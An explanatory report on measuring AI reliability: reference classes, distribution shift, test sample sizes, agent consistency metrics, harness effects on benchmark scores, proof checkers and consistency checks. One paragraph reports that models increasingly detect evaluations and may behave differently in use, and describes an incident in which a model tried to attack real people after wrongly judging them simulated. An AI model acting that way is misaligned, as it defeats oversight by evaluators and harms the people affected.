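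Buijsman argues that virtually every machine learning system is unreliable if every possible image counts towards the error rate. Many possible images are meaningless static, and a classifier with no label for "don't know" must give them some other label. Classifiers can also get realistic pictures wrong. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed an image-recognition model pictures of vehicles in different positions. It identified a school bus and a motor scooter with complete confidence in their usual positions. But it labelled the scooter a parachute when it did a wheelie, an overturned school bus a snowplough, and an overturned fire engine a bobsleigh. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses.

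Conditions can also change after training. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, some companies used AI systems that accurately predicted how much stock they would need. When the pandemic began, people suddenly bought far more face masks and hand gel, and the predictions became highly inaccurate. Fraud detectors also became less accurate because they flagged sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, when these were no longer a good sign of fraud.

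Yet Buijsman thinks people can clearly get justified beliefs from AI systems. Even a simple model can predict the prices of the kinds of houses it was trained on better than people can. If such beliefs are justified, and the systems are unreliable across the full range of possible inputs, a reliabilist has to measure reliability on only some of those inputs. Grote and colleagues describe this as a local standard of reliability.

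A sceptic could deny that these beliefs are justified, but the same reasoning would cast doubt on many perceptual beliefs. For example, some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak, which works well in the wild but would fail in a laboratory full of cardboard cut-outs.

Another reply is that Buijsman has described the process too broadly. The user's process may be believing the system about ordinary photographs, and that process is reliable across all of them. Buijsman answers that most theories classify a process by what happens in the believer's mind, and that is the same whether the hidden picture is ordinary or bizarre. Beebe's theory divides the cases more finely, but it gives no rule for when to stop dividing them.

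Buijsman also considers several other ways to choose the range:

- Cases like the training data would be too narrow if the developers left out something normal. Researchers have found, for example, that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a system read it as a speed limit.
- The designers' intentions are a poor guide, because designers can expect too much or too little. The language model GPT-3 turned out to handle tasks that its developers probably hadn't planned for.
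- Normal use would lump everybody's faces together, although a gender classifier may be very accurate for one group and poor for the rest.

His own proposal limits the range to inputs similar to the actual one, allowing only plausible changes. It also limits the range to beliefs with similar contents, so a system's report of a hammer is judged by how well the system detects hammers. He counts both the cases in which it reports a hammer and those in which it should have.

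The restriction on content makes a large difference for the hospital screening tool described earlier. The tool flagged 67 people and missed 2 who were ill, so 69 cases are relevant to the belief that someone is ill. It was right about 18 of them, or 26%. For the belief that someone is healthy, 982 cases are relevant, and it was right about 931, or 95%. A patient could therefore be justified in believing the tool when it doesn't flag her but not when it does, which seems correct.

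But counting the misses can give odd results. Suppose a tool flags only 18 of 180 ill people and never flags a healthy one. Buijsman would count all 180 ill people, so the tool would be right in only 10% of cases, even though every flag is correct. A flagged patient has excellent reason to believe she is ill, so precision, the share of flags that are correct, is the better measure for her.

Buijsman adds that the system's reliability over this range must not be an accident. In a well-known example, Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She happens to be in a district where this is true, though many buildings of other colors are fake barns, so she is right every time by luck. A system that developers trained on faces like the user's has a better claim to non-accidental reliability, because its training explains why it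 does well on them. Buijsman leaves a full account of the difference between the two cases to later work.

### Whose sense of similarity sets the range

To judge which inputs are similar, Buijsman suggests a measure of distance. One such formula compares two inputs *x* and *x*′ variable by variable:

distance(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / *m*ₖ,

where *m*ₖ is the typical spread of variable *k*. Suppose two people apply for a loan. Their incomes differ by £6,000, where the typical spread is £12,000, and their ages differ by 5 years, where it is 10. Their distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The formula looks impersonal, but somebody has to choose the variables and decide how far is too far.

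Whether two photographs count as similar can depend on the measure of similarity. The altered photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon differs very little from the original, both by eye and pixel by pixel, but the network treats the two as different. An upright bus and an overturned bus are obviously the same kind of thing to a person, but the pixels in their photographs are quite different.

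If people's sense of similarity sets the range, the range for an ordinary photograph of a panda includes many altered versions that would fool the network. Buijsman reduces this problem by counting only plausible changes. But whether a change is plausible depends on who has access to the pictures. Nobody is likely to tamper with a zoo's photo archive, but somebody may well tamper with pictures to get past a security check.

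Grouping cases by the model's measure of similarity can reveal groups that people would not have thought to examine. Suppose a tester has 100 photographs of huskies, 10 of them taken in snow, and the network that mistook huskies in snow for wolves gets only those 10 wrong. If she groups the photographs by breed, as most people would, she finds that the network classifies 90% of the huskies correctly. If she groups them by background, she finds that it misclassifies every husky in snow and none on grass, which is what an owner in northern Norway needs to know.

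Still, testers cannot group cases only by what the model treats as alike. This network treats a husky and a wolf as alike if both are standing in snow, but the user wants to know which animal it is. Choosing whichever grouping best predicts the errors would bring back Beebe's problem, because that grouping puts every error in one group and every correct answer in another.

A sensible compromise is for users to decide what they want to know, and for testers to group the inputs using anything they can learn about the model. Testers should then check the groups on new cases, because a group that only lists past mistakes won't help predict new ones. A group for huskies in snow, for example, is informative if the network also fails on new pictures of them. Strange errors remain a problem, because testers may never think of the feature that matters.

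Users may also be unable to tell when they have left the range. Buijsman cites experiments with the house-price model in which people who did not know how AI works relied on it more for unfamiliar types of houses, even though its estimates for those houses were worse than their own.

### Conditions that change

Someone who has chosen the right type of case must still decide which years to count. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, calls this the temporality problem. Forecasters predict storms more accurately than they used to because they have better instruments, but a more erratic climate could make them less accurate again. So even if "forecasting storms from observations" is the relevant process, its error rate depends on whether we count past forecasts, future ones, or only those made around now.

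Suppose a company's system makes the same number of demand forecasts each month. It is right 95% of the time for 36 months, and then only half the time for two months. Its accuracy over all 38 months is still 92.6%, but a manager who relied on that figure this week would be making a mistake.

Frise argues that every plausible choice of period has implausible consequences, and he counts this as a reason to drop reliability from theories of justification. For someone deciding whether to use a system today, the recent record is the best place to start. But it contains fewer cases than the full record, so it takes time to tell a real decline from chance variation.

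Using a system can change the conditions it operates in. Grote and colleagues point out that governments use epidemic models to decide when to lift a lockdown, and that lifting it affects the epidemic. The model's accuracy was measured before anyone had acted on its latest forecast.

Engineers have long handled this by limiting their claims. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means something only if it comes with evidence, a definition of failure, and a description of the operating conditions, including the intended users, the kinds of input they will provide and the tools the system depends on. The evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. If anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the affected parts need testing again.

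In one example, an AI assistant for maintenance workers retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed. A test run before the procedure changed would not have caught the problem, because the answer was correct then.

### How many cases a test needs

Narrowing the range of cases makes a test more relevant but leaves fewer cases in it. A system that gets 990 of 1,000 cases right has a measured accuracy of 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 98.2% to 99.5%. Its true error rate could therefore be anywhere from about half the measured 1% to nearly double it. If the testers divide the 1,000 cases into 20 groups of 50, many groups will have no errors, but that is weak evidence that the system does especially well on them.

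If a system fails at a rate *f*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives approximately 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate not yet ruled out |
|---|---|
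| 50 | About 6%, or 1 in 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,333 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000. If one trial fails, they need about 474,000 trials in total, with no other failures. An expert who took a minute to check each answer would need 5,000 hours to check 300,000 of them. The answer key would also have to be almost free of errors, because if it were wrong for one case in 1,000, a perfect system would appear to fail about 300 times.

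The trials also have to be independent. Trying 1,000 cases 300 times each gives less evidence than trying 300,000 different cases, because a model that gets a case right once will often get it right again. The rule against choosing a system on its own test cases also applies here. Suppose developers try 20 versions on the same 1,000 cases, and every version has a true error rate of 1%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will typically make about 5 errors instead of the expected 10, so its measured error rate will be about half its true rate. Grote and colleagues therefore say that developers can use a test set only once.

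Even 300,000 trials without an error don't measure a system's reliability on cases outside the range tested. Checking any number of demand forecasts from before the pandemic would not have shown how the pandemic would affect later ones.

### Four questions about AI agents

The range of cases matters even more for AI agents, which take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an average success rate leaves out most of what engineers in aviation and nuclear power want to know. They use "reliability" more broadly than this report does, for a group of properties they try to measure separately from accuracy.

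| Property | Question | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Variation across five runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when the wording, data format or tools change? | Accuracy after the change, divided by accuracy before |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will succeed? | Gap between stated confidence and actual result |
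| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Rate of violations multiplied by their severity |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks such as searching the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. To test robustness, they had a language model reword each task in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data.

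Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, by the paper's definition, improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had got right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

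When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the airline tasks with faulty answer keys, the agents' confidence looked much more accurate. An agent that solves a task and is sure of it will look overconfident if an error in the key gets its answer marked wrong.

The overall score leaves out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. If an agent broke a rule in 1% of its tasks, and every violation was of the worst kind, its safety score would still be 0.99.

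### Two agents with 80% accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its attempts that succeed. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. The formula comes from the variance of the results, *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.

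An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 1 for consistency, while one that has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

| | Always solves the same 80% | Solves each task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of solving a random task five times in a row | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of solving it at least once in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |

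Rabanser and colleagues prefer the consistent agent because its developers can find out which tasks it fails, then either fix the failures or avoid using it for those tasks. This preference is usually right for an agent that works unsupervised. But a programmer who can easily check each answer and retry the wrong ones would be better off with the inconsistent agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable, and give the example of a brainstorming tool that suggests the same ideas every time.

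The choice of cases also matters more for the consistent agent. The inconsistent agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, but the consistent agent succeeds 100% of the time on some tasks and 0% on the rest, so 80% is not its success rate on any single task. A user who could tell the two groups of tasks apart would have a perfectly reliable agent for most of her work. If she could not, 80% would be her best estimate.

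The measured scores are somewhat too high for inconsistent agents, because with only five attempts at each task, chance makes some results look more uniform than they are. An agent with a true score of 0.36 would get about 0.49 on average. The agents in the study were therefore probably even less consistent than reported. Rabanser and colleagues also used only two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each, and they say that other software could give quite different results.

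### The software around the model

Supporting software of this kind, called a harness, determines what a model can remember and which tools it can use. The strongest evidence that the harness matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games where the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for the model.

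Those were the best results from each harness, and they came from different settings for how much the model reasons. This table compares the two harnesses at the same settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The first setup also cost less, at about $23,500 compared with $26,100.

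Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was scoring so badly. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later results are consistent with it.

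The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. The 99.9% is the relevant score for a company that plans to use those features, while a company that plans to run the model in a bare setup should expect something closer to the 62.7%. Both scores measure the model and its software together, although people tend to quote them as if they measured the model alone.

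Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, says many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. Under the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement was still enormous, but it was 55 percentage points instead of 92.

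Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently in use. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which a model tried to attack real people during an evaluation, and found in reconstructions that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

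## Measures that do not rest on a human answer key

Critics of benchmarks could go beyond answer keys and claim that every measure of accuracy contains a human standard of correctness. This could mean that people always choose the question and what counts as success, or that they always determine which answers are correct. Measures for which nobody writes the answers in advance are the best test of this claim.

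| Measure | What has to be true | What checks it | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | The factors multiply to give the number | Multiplication | The number, and which factors count |
| Machine-checked proof | Each step follows from the axioms | A proof checker | The axioms and the formal statement |
| Verified software | The program has a stated property | A proof checker | The property, and the description of the computer |
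| Measured outcome | The prediction matches what happened | An instrument or a record | The outcome and the scoring rule |
| Consistency check | Related answers fit together | A rule linking the answers | The rule |

### Answers that check themselves

Suppose a tester asks an AI system for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8051, and it answers 83 and 97. She can confirm this by multiplying them, even if she didn't know the factors beforehand.

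The same check works for numbers that are very hard to factor. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each made by multiplying secret primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. Two were factored within 16 days in September 2026, both with the help of AI agents, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu announced on 3 September that he had factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits. At first he gave few details of his method, and Scientific American reported his claim, perhaps made as a joke, that he had used only "good old paper and pencil". Multiplying the factors together would show whether they were right, however he had found them.

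The second number, RSA-896, has 270 digits. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that finding its factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 30 years. Weis (2026) published both primes in *RSA-896*. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can check the other digits in a fraction of a second.

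A tester could give a system 100 numbers like 8051 to factor and check its answers by multiplying the factors, without an answer key. She would still choose the numbers, and easier ones would raise the score. She would also need a rule against answers such as 1 × 8051, but whether 83 × 97 equals 8051 does not depend on her opinion.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses two collections of mostly unsolved problems whose solutions are objects that a program can check, such as a graph or a formula. Most unsolved problems in mathematics ask for a general proof instead, so they don't fit this format. One collection dropped two problems in July 2026 because its programs might not recognise correct solutions. Its makers estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems cannot be solved in the required form, so even a perfect system would score only 60% to 90%. The other collection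 accepts some formulas if they match a known value to many decimal places. It uses a language model to reject answers that merely copy out the number, so its scoring still depends partly on a judge.

### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. People can therefore know that a proof is valid without reading it, but they still have to read the statement to know what has been proved.

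Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much reading this can save. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a Lean proof of 13 million lines. A mathematician can skip those lines, but she must check that the theorem is stated only for positive numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a statement about all natural numbers would be false.

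FrontierMath Erdős tests AI systems on 68 conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026, so nobody could have written an answer key. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A program called Comparator then checks that the system has proved exactly the statement it was given, without changing a definition or adding an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the conjectures. It solved two.

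Astra also settled one of Erdős's oldest questions, though at $405 the solution cost too much to count towards its score. The question concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of *n* such numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as anyone likes if *n* is large enough, so a grader using Erdős's opinion as the answer key would have marked its answer wrong.

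People still affect the score. Bloom chose the problems, and he calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". One problem asks how many colours a plane needs so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each number. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could earn three points.

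A failure is also harder to interpret than a success, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because it used an advanced result that was missing from Lean's library. The benchmark may therefore seriously underestimate what models can do in ordinary mathematics.

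Definitions matter even more in VP ≠ VNP, a theorem that Claude proved in November 2026. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a large table. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

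The proof came with a Lean version, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's November 2026 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the formal definitions, but not that those definitions capture what mathematicians mean by a calculation. If the definition of a calculation accidentally excluded subtraction and negative numbers, Lean would accept a proof of a much weaker result that researchers have known since the 1980s.

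### Formal statements that were wrong

Faulty formal statements are common enough to affect benchmark scores. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, which supplied 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. Contributors have corrected 291 statements in the collection so far. The researchers audited a sample of 100 statements used to compare AI systems and found that at least 14 did not match the intended mathematics. Seven were slightly different but at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Because of the four impossible statements, a perfect system could score no more than 96%, and a less capable system might get credit for proving a statement that was easier than intended.

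Sometimes the original question is flawed. Erdős Problem 978 is roughly whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values not divisible by a certain power of any prime. The original wording allowed polynomials whose values are all divisible by that power of some prime, and for those the answer is obviously no. People noticed the missing conditions while trying to write the problem in Lean, and the question now includes them.

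AI systems can introduce errors when they translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FaithformBench* by altering correct steps of reasoning to make them wrong, then giving them to AI translators. One altered step claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 3² × 5 = 45. A translator called Kimina wrote the step as a statement about natural numbers. No natural number *x* satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. When given the correct version, Kimina used real numbers, as it should have.

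All four specialised translators tested often turned false steps into provable statements. General-purpose models did this much less often. The specialised translators that handled correct steps best were also the most likely to hide mistakes.

The same thing happens with mistakes that people make naturally. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts checked a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean and found it less faithful on incorrect steps, the ones that most needed checking. They judged 22 of 117 incorrect steps to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the tool had silently corrected a student's slip because Lean would not otherwise accept the statement.

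One safeguard is to write the statement before anybody has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the proof. After a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, was announced in 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. A statement written in advance can still contain a mistake, so the collection's maintainers also inspect the statement by hand whenever someone reports solving an open problem.

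### Proofs about software

Proof checkers can also establish facts about programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. They turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that the programs would not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs.

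Unlike a test on a sample, these proofs rule out crashes over the whole stated range, which contains far more inputs than anyone could try. They do not establish that the output is correct. For example, a compression program that always returned an empty file would never crash, but it would be useless.

Bugs of this kind are hard to catch automatically because they break rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Engineers can sometimes prove a more demanding property. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib meets the published standard for its format. People wrote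 that standard and could have designed a different one, but their opinions don't affect whether the code meets it.

The proofs also depend on a description of the computer. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) praises Theorem and Anthropic for working with compiled programs, because the proofs don't rely on the compiler. But people still have to trust the formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Keles would prefer that engineers name the properties they verified instead of calling a whole program "formally verified". This is good advice, since someone who hears that a program is verified may well assume it does everything correctly.

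Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that an AI-written description of a program may not match the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples support the warning. In one case, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a data-storage program, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced a description from the original paper on Etcd's method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the software.

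Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that engineers need to state a property before they can verify it. For some qualities, there may be no property to state. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify an engine fairly precisely, but there is no formula for a good seat.

### Waiting for the outcome

Testers can check weather forecasts without a human answer key by comparing them with what instruments later record. They often use the Brier score, (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the forecast probability of rain and *o* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

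If the real chance of rain is *p*, the average score for a forecast of *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

This is lowest when *q* = *p*, so a forecaster expects her best score when she gives the probability she believes. People chose this rule, and they also choose where to put the rain gauge and how much water counts as rain. If 0.1 mm falls, the 80% forecast scores well if that amount counts as rain and badly if it doesn't. But the amount of water in the gauge doesn't depend on what the testers think.

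Medical outcomes are harder to use. Even a biopsy depends on a pathologist's judgement, and doctors are unlikely to biopsy people who seem healthy. If they had biopsied only the 67 people flagged by the hospital screening tool described earlier, they would have found the 18 who were ill but not the 2 whom the tool missed. The tool's recall would have appeared to be 100% instead of 90%. Courts have a similar problem, because nobody can find out whether a jailed suspect would have committed a crime if released.

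Measuring survival depends less on anyone's interpretation, but five-year survival after diagnosis, a convenient measure, can be misleading. Suppose 100 people will all die of a cancer at 70. Doctors normally diagnose it from symptoms at 67, so no one survives for five years after diagnosis. If an AI tool finds the cancer at 63 and treatment makes no difference, five-year survival rises from 0% to 100%, even though everyone still dies at 70.

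American health systems, for example, used a program to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that it ranked patients by predicted medical costs, a convenient stand-in for illness because the data already existed. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

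The patients were labelled with their real costs, and the mistake was to treat those costs as a measure of need. A test of how well the program predicted costs would have missed this mistake.

### Checking a system against itself

When nobody knows the right answer and no outcome will settle it soon, testers can still check whether a system's answers are compatible with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use the example of a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. It should also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise. If it gives 30%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the matches.

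In general, the tester looks for questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, even though she doesn't know the answers. Fluri and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. People can see whether it wins, but they are poor judges of whether it has evaluated a particular position correctly. They do know that if a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board makes no difference to who is winning.

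The researchers tested 200,000 such positions. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 for about 180 positions, or 0.09%. In one example, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. Both boards have the same true value, so at least one estimate was wrong by at least 34.5 points. When the researchers searched for contradictions instead of choosing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many.

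A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each in two versions that must have the same answer, and the model contradicts itself on 30. Each contradiction contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 30 of its 2,000 answers are wrong. The other 970 pairs could be all right or all wrong, so the model's error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%.

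The rule that links the answers may also be a human standard. The rule about rotating the board follows from the rules of chess. But Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. Calling this inconsistent assumes that extra crimes should never help a suspect. Almost everyone would agree with that assumption, but it is a legal and moral judgement that logic alone doesn't require.

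### Which version of the claim survives

In every one of these cases, people choose the question and what counts as success. Those choices can have serious consequences, such as patients missing out on extra care. But people don't always determine the correct answer. They do when the standard depends on judgement, such as whether a joke is offensive, but not for factoring, proofs or rainfall.

People invented the rules of chess and chose Lean's axioms, and with different axioms some theorems might no longer be provable. But people who choose a set of rules don't choose what follows from them, and often don't know what does. For example, Erdős spent decades with a conjecture about whole numbers that turned out to be false.

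Avoiding a human answer key often means answering a narrower question or waiting longer for the answer. Claude could prove that a program never crashes without showing that it does what its users want. A proof checker such as Lean cannot determine whether a patient has cancer. A hospital can get a pathologist's diagnosis this week or wait several years to see what happens to the patient, and for most treatment decisions it will have to rely on the pathologist.

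## How low an error rate must be, and comparison with people

An error rate of 1% would be excellent for a spam filter but far too high for a machine that matches blood to patients. Even when the error rate has been measured perfectly, on a fair sample with an accurate answer key, someone still has to decide whether it is low enough to use the machine. People usually decide by considering how much harm an error would cause or how often a person doing the same job gets it wrong.

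Computational reliabilists have said little about how reliable a process must be. A process that is right "most of the time" could be right only 51% of the time. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt call this one of two major flaws. The other is that the theory treats reliability as a property of the computer alone.

### The person reading the screen

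Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA. A police officer can send it into a suspected bomb laboratory, where it recognises objects and maps radiation. Its screen might show "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer could easily take this to mean the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the same output can lead to a reliably formed belief in one person and an unreliably formed one in another.

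Suppose the robot reports "door, 100%" 100 times and is right 90 times. A novice who believes every report is right 90% of the time. A trained officer knows that the robot confuses doors with tall cupboards, so she disregards 12 doubtful reports, 8 of which are wrong. She believes the other 88, and 86 of those (about 98%) are right. For the novice to be right as often, engineers would have to eliminate eight of the robot's ten mistakes.

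The radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may have other sources. It also doesn't show alpha or beta radiation that gamma rays overlay. An officer who assumes a blank area is safe could be badly wrong, even if the map has passed every test with solid sources.

A reliabilist can accept most of this. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán now describes the process as including the setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm, though they say he doesn't work out the consequences. They also agree that "computer reliability", which testers measure by accuracy, precision and recall, still strongly affects how well the person and the computer do together. The practical disagreement is about which figure to report. If a machine acts alone, its own error rate may be enough. A police force that buys the robot needs to know how often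 its officers will be right when they use it, and testing the robot alone cannot establish that.

### Whether the stakes affect justification

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the threshold for reliability should rise with the moral stakes. They rely on a well-known philosophical example in which someone passes her bank on a Friday, sees a long queue, and decides to make her deposit on Saturday because she remembers that the bank is open then. If a late deposit would cost her only a small fine, most people would say she knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, many would say she doesn't know until she has checked the opening hours, even though her memory is the same. Philosophers call the idea that practical stakes can affect knowledge or justification "pragmatic encroachment".

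The robot's radiation map must therefore be right far more often than a map whose mistakes would be harmless. Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes require people to give fuller reasons for relying on a system, and that testers may need separate error limits for false positives, false negatives and different social groups.

Epistemic purists, who oppose this view, answer much as the reliabilist did with the example of the gun: the stakes affect only what people should do. A purist can still set a strict threshold for action. Let *e* be the chance that the map is wrong when it shows a room as safe, *H* the harm of entering a contaminated room, and *C* the cost of sending in a second detector first. If the second detector would catch the mistake, going straight in makes sense only when *e* × *H* is less than *C*, or

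*e* < *C*/*H*.

If an error would be 10,000 times as bad as having to check, the map must be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. If an error would be only 20 times as bad, an error rate just under 5% is good enough.

The purist's argument seems stronger. On Schmidt and Blatt's view, an officer about to enter the room and a colleague filing the map in an archive could have the same training and evidence, yet only the colleague might be justified in believing the map. Using the formula leads to the same advice for the officer without this odd result. But the dispute hardly affects testers, who have to ask about harm either way.

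### Relying on certificates

Few police officers could estimate *e* themselves. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's AI components, and nobody can easily find out how carefully each one worked. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think most users, and the public, must depend on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to scrutiny.

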